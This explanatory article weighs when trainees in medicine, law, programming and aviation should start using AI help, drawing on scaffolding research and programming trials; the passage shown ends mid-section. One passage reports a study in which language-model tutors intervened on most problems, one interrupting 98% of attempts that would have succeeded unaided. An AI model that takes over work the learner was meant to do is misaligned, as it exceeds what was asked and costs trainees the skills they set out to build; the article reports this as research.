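# When to introduce AI assistance in professional training

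## How professional training works and where AI enters it

AI assistance in professional training means that people still learning an occupation use AI systems on the tasks they are meant to be learning. Medical students, junior lawyers, new programmers and student pilots can all have such help from their first day. Whether they should is a question of sequencing, which concerns the order and stages of training in which they work with and without AI. Early help can let beginners do harder work than they could otherwise attempt, but it can also do the part of the work they would have learned from.

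### Four training paths

A doctor starts with several years of medical school, at first mostly in classrooms and later on hospital wards, where students question and examine patients and present their findings to a senior doctor. After graduation, they spend a longer period doing paid hospital work under supervision, called residency in the United States. A first-year resident admits patients and proposes a diagnosis and a plan, and the supervising physician points out what they missed. A few years later, the same resident may run a ward at night and call the supervisor only when unsure. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025), a literature review, describes the principle as a gradual increase in complexity and autonomy. Supervisors increasingly make a formal decision, called entrustment, at each step.

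Lawyers learn doctrine and how to read cases at university or law school, and usually sit a professional examination. Some countries, including England and Canada, also require a period of supervised work before granting a licence. Lawyers learn much of the craft in their first years of practice. Juniors search thousands of documents for the few that matter to a dispute, research points of law, and draft memos and contract clauses, which a partner corrects heavily. They take on negotiations and important hearings later.

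Most programmers need no licence, and some never take a degree. A new hire typically starts by fixing small faults in an existing program. Before a change joins the shared code, a more experienced colleague reads it and comments on it. This is called code review, and for many juniors it is the main teaching they get. They move on to larger features, then to designing whole systems, and then to keeping those systems running, which can mean fixing failures in the middle of the night.

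An airline pilot learns to fly a small aircraft with an instructor, then alone, and later qualifies to fly by instruments, to fly for pay and to fly a particular type of airliner. Much of the later training takes place in simulators because an instructor can simulate an engine failure there without risk. New airline pilots first carry passengers beside a training captain, then work as first officers beside ordinary captains. Of the four occupations, this one has the most tightly regulated stages, and pilots continue to take tests throughout their careers.

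### Foundational judgment

These years should give a trainee foundational judgment, meaning the ability to frame a case, choose a course of action and notice errors without help. Later professional work, including supervising an AI, depends on it.

Suppose a resident sees a 58-year-old man with sudden chest pain. Before opening any software, the resident writes down the possible causes: a heart attack, a clot in the lung, or a tear in the wall of the aorta. The resident includes the tear because the man's blood pressure differs between his two arms. The resident then types a summary into an AI system but forgets to include the second blood pressure, and the AI returns a sensible list that omits the tear. The resident can spot the omission by comparing the two lists. This matters because the blood thinners given for a heart attack or a clot can kill a patient whose aorta is tearing. Someone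 who had read the AI's list first might still have thought of the tear, but would have had less reason to look for it. Guidance reported by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) makes it a rule for students to think through a problem themselves before using AI.

Doctors' performance without AI matters because in much of the world they will not always have it. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* points to rural and low-income regions where nobody can count on a stable connection or a device. In well-equipped hospitals, it matters mainly because doctors need to catch the AI's errors. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a large language model, the kind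 of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Alenezi (2026) makes the objection more strongly for software in *Educating the Agentic Engineer*. Programmers now spend more of their effort specifying and reviewing code that AI writes, so a course that only teaches students to write code without AI prepares them for "a shrinking slice of professional activity". Yet Alenezi also wants courses to protect foundational understanding, arguing that nobody can supervise work they do not understand. How much unaided practice that understanding requires is still disputed.

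### What AI does in the four jobs

The word "AI" covers several different kinds of help. An answer-giving assistant returns a finished product, such as a diagnosis, a summary of case law or a draft clause. A tutor may run on the same language model, but it holds the answer back, asks questions and comments on the learner's attempt. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat suggests that the two carry different risks, because a direct diagnosis may let the trainee skip the effort, while Socratic questions may support it. A detection aid marks a suspicious spot on an X-ray or a growth on an endoscopy screen while a human looks at the same image. A coding agent accepts a goal, plans the steps, writes and runs the code, and returns the result for review. Cockpit automation (the autopilot, the automatic throttle, the flight management computer)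 holds the course, height and speed that the crew have entered. Most of it is conventional control engineering and decades old, but pilots have dealt with the question of when to introduce such help in training for longer than anyone else.

In medicine, AI is currently used mostly for clerical work and looking things up. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question on their own practice, 72% used at least one AI application, up from 48% in 2024. (A higher figure, 81%, includes doctors who were unsure which AI applications their practice offered.) In the survey, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and only 17% to assist with diagnosis. AInauten's *What happens when medical students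 rely on AI*, a digest of an opinion piece by Simar Bajaj and Joseph Sakran, reports that about two-thirds of US doctors actively use a single chatbot, OpenEvidence, for puzzling symptoms, drug interactions and guidelines. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's 39%, and the two figures probably count different things. Among the surveyed physicians, 70% were somewhat or very concerned that AI would make current students and residents lose skills, while 28% had the same concern about their own skills.

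Estimates of AI adoption among lawyers vary widely depending on who runs the survey. Blake (2026), in *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*, reports that 28% of American firms with 20 or more lawyers have fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with at least 150 lawyers, the share is 56%. *Scaling up*, by LexisNexis, which sells AI research tools to lawyers, reports 94% adoption among 543 legal professionals in the UK. These figures are not specific to beginners. For recent graduates, Mach (2026), in *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022*, reports that just over half of that class regularly uses AI at work, and So (2026), in *A significant percentage of US law school grads rarely uses AI*, reports that many graduates rarely use the tools they have.

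Programmers have gone furthest in adopting AI. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey use at least one AI tool in their work. Among those who use coding assistants or agents, 73% do so daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). They mainly use them to generate code in areas they already know (67%) and to look for bugs (61%); only 20% use AI to deploy or repair live systems. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a smaller poll in April, in which 37% of respondents used agents daily at work, up from 14% in 2025. The figure was 38% for students and 40% for developers, so people learning the trade hand work to agents about as often as people who already practise it.

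Developers' trust in AI is more limited than their use of it. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. Verifying output is what beginners do worst. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that the respondents behind all of these programming figures volunteer, mostly through Stack Overflow's own channels, and that the question about AI use changed in 2026, which makes comparison with earlier years less reliable.

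Automation is already standard in airline flying. Crews of modern jets usually fly by hand briefly after take-off and before landing, and leave most of the rest to the autopilot.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Abdulnour and colleagues centre their warning on cognitive offloading, letting a tool do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. They welcome it for rote tasks because it frees working memory for harder ones, but they see three risks when trainees offload clinical reasoning itself. Deskilling is losing a skill one already had, never-skilling is failing to form an essential skill, and mis-skilling is learning an AI's errors or biases as if they were correct.

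The review presented the three terms as a set for medical educators but did not coin them, and it cites an earlier source. "Deskilling" is much older. Natali and colleagues trace it to Harry Braverman's 1974 account of how industry breaks skilled work into standardised tasks. They use "upskilling inhibition" for something close to never-skilling, emphasising the trainee's lost chances to practise.

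An experienced physician who lets an AI write every list of possible diagnoses may get worse at writing them, which is called deskilling. OnlineMedEd, a medical education company, describes never-skilling, in which a trainee hands over the first list during the years when they should be learning to write one. Mis-skilling can happen to either of them. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, gives the example of a learner who absorbs a biased link between a patient's race or gender and a diagnosis, then repeats it when reasoning alone. The order of training most directly affects never-skilling, since a deskilled doctor at least has a skill to recover.

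Ke and colleagues give a fuller account of that risk in *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education*, a 2026 Perspective (an argued article with no new experiment) in the journal Nature Medicine. Nan Liu, one of its authors, discussed it with Cottingham (2026) in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*. The Perspective describes three processes. The AI supplies answers, so students never develop the reasoning. They also fail to learn when to trust an output and when to check it. And they gradually lose the habit of monitoring their own thinking and noticing when they are unsure. As a remedy, Ke and colleagues propose that students first show they can reason independently, then practise finding and correcting the AI's errors, and only then work with it under supervision.

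Ke and colleagues base this risk model on learning theory and early signals from outside the clinic. Developments Today's *Why the warning is gaining urgency* notes that they do not claim direct evidence from medical education. Monnerat says more bluntly that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking, and that never-skilling is "a risk model and research agenda, not a proven phenomenon". Medical educators disagree about what to do in the meantime. Laurah Turner, who leads work on AI at the University of Cincinnati's medical college, has put AI exercises into courses from the first year onward. Turner told Cottingham that AI seems to help when it demands effort from the student, but conceded that nobody has yet run the matched comparisons that would settle the question.

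### How to tell whether a trainee has learned

Those comparisons need to distinguish assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task with the AI available, from unassisted performance, which is how well the same person does without it. Suppose an AI gets 90% of a set of cases right. One student would score 60% alone and another has worked up to 75%, but both copy the AI and score 90%. Their assisted scores don't reflect the 15-point difference in what they can do alone. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds a reason why assisted scores can mislead: the effort that makes practice slower and more error-prone can also make the learning last, so help that removes the effort may raise a student's score today but lower it next month.

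Quinn cites a systematic review of AI that helps dental students find tooth decay on X-rays. Students found more decay in some studies, but the educational benefits were inconsistent, the certainty of the evidence was very low, and there was little sign of lasting learning.

Asking the trainees does not solve the problem. Alenezi describes struggling novice programmers who finish AI-assisted exercises with an "illusion of competence", convinced that they performed better than they did.

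Researchers test trainees again without the AI. An unassisted test straight after practice shows what trainees can do alone, though some of that may be recent memory of the practice. A delayed test, given days or weeks later, shows what they have retained. A transfer test sets new problems that call for the same skill. For example, a resident who practised on chest pain in middle-aged men might get a young woman with breathlessness. Someone who has only memorised the practice cases will tend to fail this test.

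A fair comparison also needs similar groups. If trainees choose whether to use AI, the weaker ones may choose it more often, and their lower scores later would be weak evidence of the AI's effect. A randomised trial assigns AI help by chance, so ability, motivation and everything else tend to even out between the groups, more reliably as the groups get larger.

Say that researchers randomly assign 200 trainees, 100 to practise with AI and 100 without, and then test everyone unassisted. The AI group averages 62 points and the other group 68. Whether six points is a lot depends on how widely individual scores vary. If their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 12 points in both groups, the standardised effect size is

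(62 − 68) / 12 = −0.5.

Papers report this number as "0.5 SD", as Cohen's d, or as Hedges' g, which shrinks it slightly to correct for small samples. Readers can use the number to compare trials that used different tests. If scores follow a bell curve, −0.5 means that the average trainee in the AI group did about as well as someone at the 31st percentile of the other group. On a test with a spread of 24 points, the same six-point gap would be an effect of only −0.25.

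The number of trainees also matters. With 100 in each group, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about −0.8 to −0.2. With ten in each group, it would run from about −1.4 to +0.4, so the data would fit either serious harm or a modest benefit.

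## How temporary help builds skill: scaffolding and fading

Education researchers were studying how much help to give learners and when to take it away decades before AI chatbots existed. Their experiments suggest that using AI early in training could help or harm learners, depending largely on how much they already know and which parts of the work they still do themselves.

### Scaffolding and apprenticeship

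In 1976 the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross published *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving*, which describes how one tutor helped small children build a wooden structure. The psychologists called this help scaffolding. It let a child finish a task that was "beyond his unassisted efforts" and, like scaffolding on a building, it would be removed once the child could manage without it. The University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists six things such a tutor does: win the child's interest, cut the number of steps, keep the child working towards the goal, point out where the child's attempt differs from the ideal, limit frustration, and demonstrate, which is the only one that comes close to supplying the answer.

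Teachers and researchers soon linked scaffolding to an older idea, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which is the gap between what learners can solve alone and what they can solve with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. A medical student might list the causes of chest pain unaided, rank them only when a senior doctor asks the right questions, and be unable to manage a patient in shock however good the guidance. Ranking the causes is in the student's zone, so help should do the most good there. Wood and the other inventors of scaffolding did not originally cite Vygotsky, as Hendrick notes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*. The later link gave teachers a way to act on his rather vague theory.

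In *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (1986), Collins, Brown and Newman applied the same thinking to mental skills, starting from the anthropologist Jean Lave's account of a tailoring shop in West Africa. An apprentice there first watches the master do the whole job many times, which Collins and colleagues call modelling. The apprentice then tries it while the master coaches. Scaffolding is the part of coaching that makes the whole job possible for a beginner, such as reminders and help with the hard parts. Once the apprentice grasps the skill, the master fades, gradually reducing help to occasional hints and corrections.

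Collins and colleagues thought watching the master matters more than it seems to, because it gives apprentices a mental picture of the job. With that picture, they can concentrate on doing the job, make sense of the master's corrections, and later judge their own work without the master.

Tailoring is easy to watch, but clinical or legal reasoning happens in someone's head. Collins and colleagues therefore wanted teachers to reason aloud, and experts and students to take turns on the same problem so that students could compare their reasoning with the expert's. A finished diagnosis or contract clause from an AI is a poor substitute because it shows the trainee a good result but not how to reach it, unless the trainee asks for the steps and studies them.

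But they called letting the job decide what learners practise "one of the great inefficiencies of traditional apprenticeship". A junior lawyer may have learned all there is to learn from reading documents by the hundredth, but reads the thousandth because the client needs it read. They wanted teachers to choose tasks for their teaching value, make them gradually more complex, and vary the setting so that the skill carries over. By that reasoning, AI could take over some junior work without loss of learning, but it is difficult to know which work.

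### Contingency, fading and transfer of responsibility

Teachers and software companies now use "scaffolding" for almost any kind of help. In *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of the previous decade's research, Janneke van de Pol, Monique Volman and Jos Beishuizen narrowed the term again by identifying three characteristics. The first is contingency, which means matching the help to what the learner has just shown they can or cannot do. The second is fading, the gradual withdrawal of help. The third is transfer of responsibility, which means the learner takes charge of the task.

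Help can fade without the learner taking on more responsibility. A junior programmer might get shorter hints from an AI each week but still wait for a hint before starting. The programmer then writes more of the code but makes no more of the decisions. In *Distributed Cognition as a Lens to Understand the Effects of Scaffolds* (2011), Brian Belland treats the transfer of responsibility to the learner as the goal, and fading as only one way to achieve it.

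The contingent shift principle is a simple rule for achieving contingency: help increases after a failure and decreases after a success. Van de Pol, Volman and colleagues (2015) explain why this should work in *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom*. Learners who get too much help process it superficially because they don't have to connect it with what they know. Learners who get too little have so much to hold in mind that they can't make those connections.

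The rule is famous largely because of an experiment that Wood and two colleagues published in 1978. They taught 32 young children a construction task by four methods, with eight children per method, and the children who got contingent help did far better afterwards. Hendrick gives the effect sizes as 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations. At 3.25, the average child in the contingent group would outscore more than 99.9% of the others, which is not believable for any teaching method. With groups of eight, chance alone could also produce a large difference.

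Nobody repeated the experiment directly for more than 40 years, until Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) did so with 285 three-year-olds in *What it takes to tutor*. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, and randomly assigned the children to a demonstration, spoken instructions, a mixture of the two, or contingent help. The tutors followed their instructions about as accurately as in the original (69% compared with 70%). When the children then tried the task alone, those who had received contingent help did no better than the others.

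Hendrick notes that children's scores under the other three methods were much the same in both experiments, but that the eight children who got contingent help in 1978 made far more attempts than those in the replication. Those eight may simply have been a lively group, which could help explain the 1978 result.

The replication seriously weakens the case for applying the rule mechanically. It is weaker evidence about adults, who can explain what confuses them and usually want to learn the task. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit said that scaffolding still works to some degree, though less well than people believed, and that much depends on timing and dosage. Wood had come to a similar view some 25 years after the original experiment, admitting to being unable to say in advance how long to let a learner struggle and assuming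 that others couldn't either.

Van de Pol and colleagues tested contingency under more ordinary conditions, with 30 Dutch teachers and 768 students aged 12 to 15 who studied the European Union in small groups. Seventeen of the teachers took part in a programme on giving contingent help. In groups that worked alone for long stretches, students learned more when the help was highly contingent, once the researchers allowed for how hard the students tried. In groups that got help often, students learned more when it was less contingent. Perhaps frequently checking students' understanding interrupts them too much. The researchers did not assign the frequency of help at random, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of teaching methods in the toddlers' trial. Still, it casts some doubt on the idea that an AI tutor should continually assess the learner and step in.

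### Worked examples and expertise reversal

Beginners generally learn more from studying a worked example, a problem with its solution set out step by step, than from trying to solve the same problem unaided. The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, so a beginner who is searching for the next step has little capacity left for noticing why a step works.

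The same example can hinder someone who already knows the method. Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that support which reduces the load on a beginner may not help a more knowledgeable learner, and may even do harm. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. An experienced resident who must read an explanation of each step spends effort matching it to a method they would have applied without thinking.

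A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined the results of 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more help, by about 0.5 standard deviations, while those with more knowledge did better with less help, by about 0.4.

Both effects are substantial and point in opposite directions, so any fixed amount of help will be wrong for some trainees. A hospital that gave first-year and fourth-year residents the same AI tutor with the same detailed explanations should expect to hold one group back. Most of the evidence comes from comparing people who know less with people who know more. It is reasonable to infer that the effects also apply to a single trainee over several years, but few experiments have followed anyone for that long.

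### When difficulty helps

Other experiments seem to support the opposite approach for beginners. In productive failure, students try a problem before being taught how to solve it, usually fail, and then receive instruction. Manu Kapur, who developed the method, had some Indian ninth-graders try to invent a measure of how consistent a footballer's scoring was before a teacher explained the standard deviation. Others got the explanation first and then solved problems. Both groups did the calculation equally well, but those who had tried the problem first understood the idea better and did better on a transfer test.

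Tanmay Sinha and Kapur later pooled 53 studies in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021). Problem solving first had an advantage of 0.36 standard deviations over instruction first (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), and up to 0.58 in studies that kept closely to Kapur's design. According to *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the initial attempt helps only when a later step pulls the students' ideas together, for instance by contrasting them or building on them. A trainee who struggles with a case and then goes home without this step would therefore miss the benefit.

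Some material also seems to suit explanation before problem-solving. Greg Ashman, Slava Kalyuga and Sweller taught Australian primary-school pupils about the energy efficiency of light bulbs in two randomised experiments. Pupils who received the explanation first did better on problems like those they had practised, and when the material was more complicated, they also did better on new problems. Beginners may need enough background to make a sensible attempt at a problem before they can learn from failing at it.

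Productive failure is one of what the psychologist Robert Bjork calls desirable difficulties, which make practice harder but improve later memory. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke demonstrated another in 2006 by having students read a short passage, then either reread it or try to recall it without looking. The students who reread it remembered more after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%), so an instructor who tested only on the first day would have chosen the less effective method for long-term memory.

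In 1990 Carolee Winstein and Richard Schmidt found a similar effect with feedback when they had people practise an arm movement. Some were told how far off they were after every attempt, while others were told after only half their attempts on average, and less often as practice went on. The two groups performed about equally well during practice, but the group given less feedback was more accurate on a later test without feedback. According to the guidance hypothesis, feedback guides learners towards the right movement, but they also come to depend on it and so do not learn to detect their own errors.

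That last point applies to foundational judgment, since noticing errors is part of it. But the analogy is limited, because you can feel that an arm has moved too far, while writing a legal memo that misses the governing case feels the same as writing one that cites it. Trainees who get less feedback on such work may repeat the same mistake for months.

### The assistance dilemma

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who built mathematics tutoring software, used the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of how to balance giving learners information against withholding it so that they produce it themselves. According to Hou and colleagues, learners can succeed without learning if a tutor does the work on request, but they can also fail and still not learn if it only asks questions.

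If both risks are real, learning should rise with the amount of help, reach a peak, and then fall. The peak should also move towards less help as the learner gains experience. A small model shows how such a curve can arise. Let *h* be the share of a problem that the helper does, from 0 (no help) to 1 (a finished answer), and let *k* be the learner's chance of solving it alone. Suppose that help raises the chance of success from *k* towards certainty in a straight line, so that it equals *k* + (1 − *k*)*h*. Suppose too that learners learn only from the part they do themselves, 1 − *h*, and only when the attempt succeeds. Then expected learning is

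L = (1 − *h*) × (*k* + (1 − *k*)*h*).

| Chance of solving it alone | No help | Quarter of the work | Half | Three quarters | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (beginner) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 30% (intermediate) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 60% (experienced) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0 |

The beginner learns most when the helper does a little under half the work (*h* = 0.44), the intermediate learner when it does a little over a quarter (*h* = 0.29), and the experienced learner with no help. These numbers illustrate a general pattern and don't come from an experiment. The zero in the last column applies to a trainee who takes the answer and moves on. A worked example also gives the complete solution, but it teaches beginners well because they study it.

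The model also doesn't account for the order of practice and instruction. A failed attempt adds nothing in the model, but Kapur's students learned from theirs because an explanation followed. They received as much instruction as the comparison group, only later. This resolves much of the apparent conflict with worked examples, since a trainee can try first, fail, and then study a complete solution. Researchers still disagree about when the first attempt is worth the time, which seems to depend on how complicated the material is and how much the trainee already knows.

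Hou and colleagues raise a different objection to a single scale of help. They separate how much of the work a system does from what the learner must decide before getting help. Suppose a student programmer is writing a checkout page and has to choose whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. Once the student has chosen, an AI could type the entire program, and the student would still have made the key decision. On the table's scale, this would count as a great deal of help. Their distinction may be more useful for a profession in which AI increasingly does the typing.

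### A four-step problem

Faded worked examples are the clearest case of removing scaffolding according to a plan. For example, a trainee might need to learn to set a pump that delivers a drug into a vein. The first patient weighs 80 kg, the prescribed dose is 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the bag holds 400 mg of the drug in 250 mL of fluid.

1. Dose per minute: 5 × 80 = 400 micrograms.
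2. Dose per hour: 400 × 60 = 24,000 micrograms, or 24 mg.
3. Concentration in the bag: 400 / 250 = 1.6 mg per mL.
4. Pump rate: 24 / 1.6 = 15 mL per hour.

The trainee studies this complete solution, then meets a new patient in each round and takes over one more step, starting from the end.

| Round | Dose per minute | Dose per hour | Concentration | Pump rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shown | shown | shown | shown |
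| 2 | shown | shown | shown | trainee |
| 3 | shown | shown | trainee | trainee |
| 4 | shown | trainee | trainee | trainee |
| 5 | trainee | trainee | trainee | trainee |

In round 2, the patient weighs 60 kg and needs 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute from the same kind of bag. The tutor shows that the dose is 36 mg an hour and the concentration is 1.6 mg per mL, so the trainee only has to divide to get 22.5 mL an hour. In round 3, the bag is weaker, with 200 mg in 250 mL, and the trainee must also work out its concentration, 0.8 mg per mL.

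So far the fading follows a fixed timetable. To make it contingent on the trainee's performance, the tutor would watch for errors. If a trainee multiplied by the concentration in round 3 instead of dividing, the tutor would work the pump-rate step again for the next patient. The trainee would take over the dose per hour only after getting the pump rate right.

Alexander Renkl, Robert Atkinson and colleagues tested this method in one classroom experiment and two laboratory experiments, reported in *From Example Study to Problem Solving* (2002). Their comparison groups repeatedly studied a complete example and then solved a complete problem, with no partly worked examples in between. The groups with faded examples did better on new problems that resembled the practice ones, but the evidence for very different problems was weaker. Removing the last step first worked better than removing the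 first step first, perhaps because the trainee then completes a whole problem in every round.

The pump calculation is a procedure that divides neatly into steps, but judgment rarely does. The first step in a clinical or legal case is often deciding what kind of problem it is. A programme that fades help from the last step backwards leaves that first step with the tutor longest. If a busy hospital stopped at round 4, its trainees would have practised every step except deciding what kind of problem they face, which is the one they most need.

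### Does fading show a measurable benefit?

Before chatbots, scaffolding programs typically gave students hints, questions, feedback or expert demonstrations as they worked on open-ended problems. The largest meta-analysis of these programs, *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), combines 333 outcomes from 144 experiments in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, with learners from primary school to adult education. Scaffolding raised scores by 0.46 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 68th. Adults gained the most, which is encouraging for professional training.

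Fading itself made no detectable difference. Programs that changed the amount of help did no better than programs that kept it constant, and it did not matter whether the changes followed a timetable or the learner's performance.

Two smaller analyses by the same group, Belland, Walker and colleagues, had found differences between ways of adjusting help, but neither difference held up in the larger set. *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2015) found an average effect of 0.53 and warned designers against fading on a fixed timetable, which did worse than no fading. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* covered 35 studies, with an average effect of 0.44, and found that changing the help according to performance worked better than fixed fading.

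I would give the 144 studies more weight than the early ones, but they are a poor test of fading because the help never changed in about two-thirds of them. The rest differed in subject, age group and much else, so a real benefit could easily go undetected. Renkl and colleagues kept the subject constant and varied the fading, and they found an advantage, at least on similar problems.

Those older programs also differ from a modern chatbot, which can do the whole task. They offer hints, so students still have to solve the problem themselves, and students who no longer need a hint can ignore it. The 2017 result is therefore no evidence that trainees can keep an answer-giving AI at hand throughout their training without harming their learning.

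Prompts to plan and check one's own work also tend to help. *Effects of regulated learning scaffolding on regulation strategies and academic performance* pools 46 articles and reports an average effect of 0.59, but 104 of its 138 effect sizes measure how students managed their learning, and only 34 measure academic performance. Research on AI has not yet filled the gap on fading. For example, *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* includes a test three weeks after students stopped using an AI writing coach, but it does not vary how quickly the coaching faded.

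### What the theory predicts for AI help

Early AI help should speed up beginners' learning when it shows the steps, explains them and then lets the trainee take over. Trainees who know enough to make a sensible attempt should first try briefly without help, then get the AI's explanation immediately afterwards. When the material is new and complicated, a worked example should come first. An AI that only gives the answer improves assisted performance immediately but leaves the trainee little to learn from.

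If AI help is constant, trainees' performance should overstate how much they have learned. They would do well while the AI was available but worse than expected on a delayed test without it, much as the students who reread their passage did after a week. The AI's explanations would also teach them less as they gained experience.

Current assistants may tend to help too early and too often unless instructed otherwise. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, had four language models act as teachers while a weaker model, the student, worked through 1,500 problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers. The teachers saw the student's reasoning a few words at a time and could step in once per problem. They stepped in on 90% of problems, on average after seeing 18% of the attempt. One teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, interrupted 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded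 without help. Human volunteers doing the same job on brain teasers stepped in later and less often, and were more likely to give a hint than a full solution.

When Teo and colleagues showed the models the complete attempt and whether its answer was right, the models intervened on only 54% of problems, and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. The models could hold back when given evidence that help was unnecessary, but they lacked a way to distinguish a stuck student from a slow one partway through an attempt. Wood had found that human tutors struggled with the same judgment. The student in this experiment was also a language model, so the results show how AI teachers behave but not how much a human trainee would have learned.

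Introducing AI assistance only once trainees can do the task alone carries the least risk of never-skilling, but it withholds help during the period when help teaches most. A first-year student who had to wait until the third year for AI help would lose the benefit that beginners get from worked examples, unless a human supplied it. Scaffolding research is about how people acquire a skill, so hospitals can't use it to decide how much unaided practice a qualified doctor needs to keep one.

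It also does not say how to take away a tool that the trainee will use for the rest of their career. Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, observe that generative AI adapts to the learner from one reply to the next, which makes it hard to judge when and how to withdraw support. They want software that can detect whether a student has mastered something or only completed the task. A master tailor has other work to do and eventually stops answering an apprentice's questions, but a general-purpose chatbot will write the whole memo as readily in a trainee's fourth year as on the first day. The trainee, the supervisor or whoever sets up the software therefore has to decide to withdraw it.

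## Answers, hints and explanations: what the programming trials show

Researchers have tested the predictions of scaffolding research with learners who use chatbots and coding assistants, often in programming. Their trials mostly support the warning about finished answers. There is less evidence that hints and explanations teach more than ordinary practice.

### A school experiment as the template

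The trials with programmers resemble an earlier experiment in school mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high school students GPT-4 while they practised problems, then tested them without it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that nearly 1,000 students in Turkey took part, in three groups. One group practised with GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group used only traditional resources. The practice sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to the summary *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

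During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the control group. Bastani and colleagues think these students had used the AI as a "crutch". Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that he had not expected any harm.

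The GPT Tutor students did about as well on the exam as the control group, even though their practice grades had more than doubled. The hints therefore seem to have prevented the damage without measurably improving exam results. They may not be the only reason the damage was prevented, because GPT Tutor also made fewer errors than GPT Base, as Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) point out in *AI Meets the Classroom*.

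### Fifty-two developers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar comparison with 52 freelance and professional programmers. All of them used the programming language Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio, the library of ready-made Python code they had to learn. Trio helps a program do several jobs at once by switching to another job whenever one has to wait.

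They had up to 35 minutes for two exercises: writing a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and writing code to fetch records and handle missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read Trio code and find errors in it. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because an AI or a web search can easily fix syntax errors.

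The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The standardised effect size was 0.738. With 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3. The harm could therefore be small or very large, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.01).

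The AI group gained little in return. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The time saved was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI completed the second exercise, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The largest gap in quiz scores was in debugging, which means finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin attribute this gap to the number of errors participants ran into during the exercises. The typical participant had three without AI and one with it. Some of these errors involved concepts specific to Trio. For example, a programmer who leaves out the word "await" in front of certain Trio functions gets a warning. To see what went wrong, the programmer has to understand how Trio pauses and resumes jobs, which was a topic on the quiz.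 This explanation is plausible and fits the research on productive failure, but it remains a hypothesis because the trial did not vary the number of errors.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings to get a group that worked without AI. A law firm that only asks its juniors to draft without AI should probably expect similar lapses.

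### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings of the AI group and sorted the participants by how they had used the assistant.

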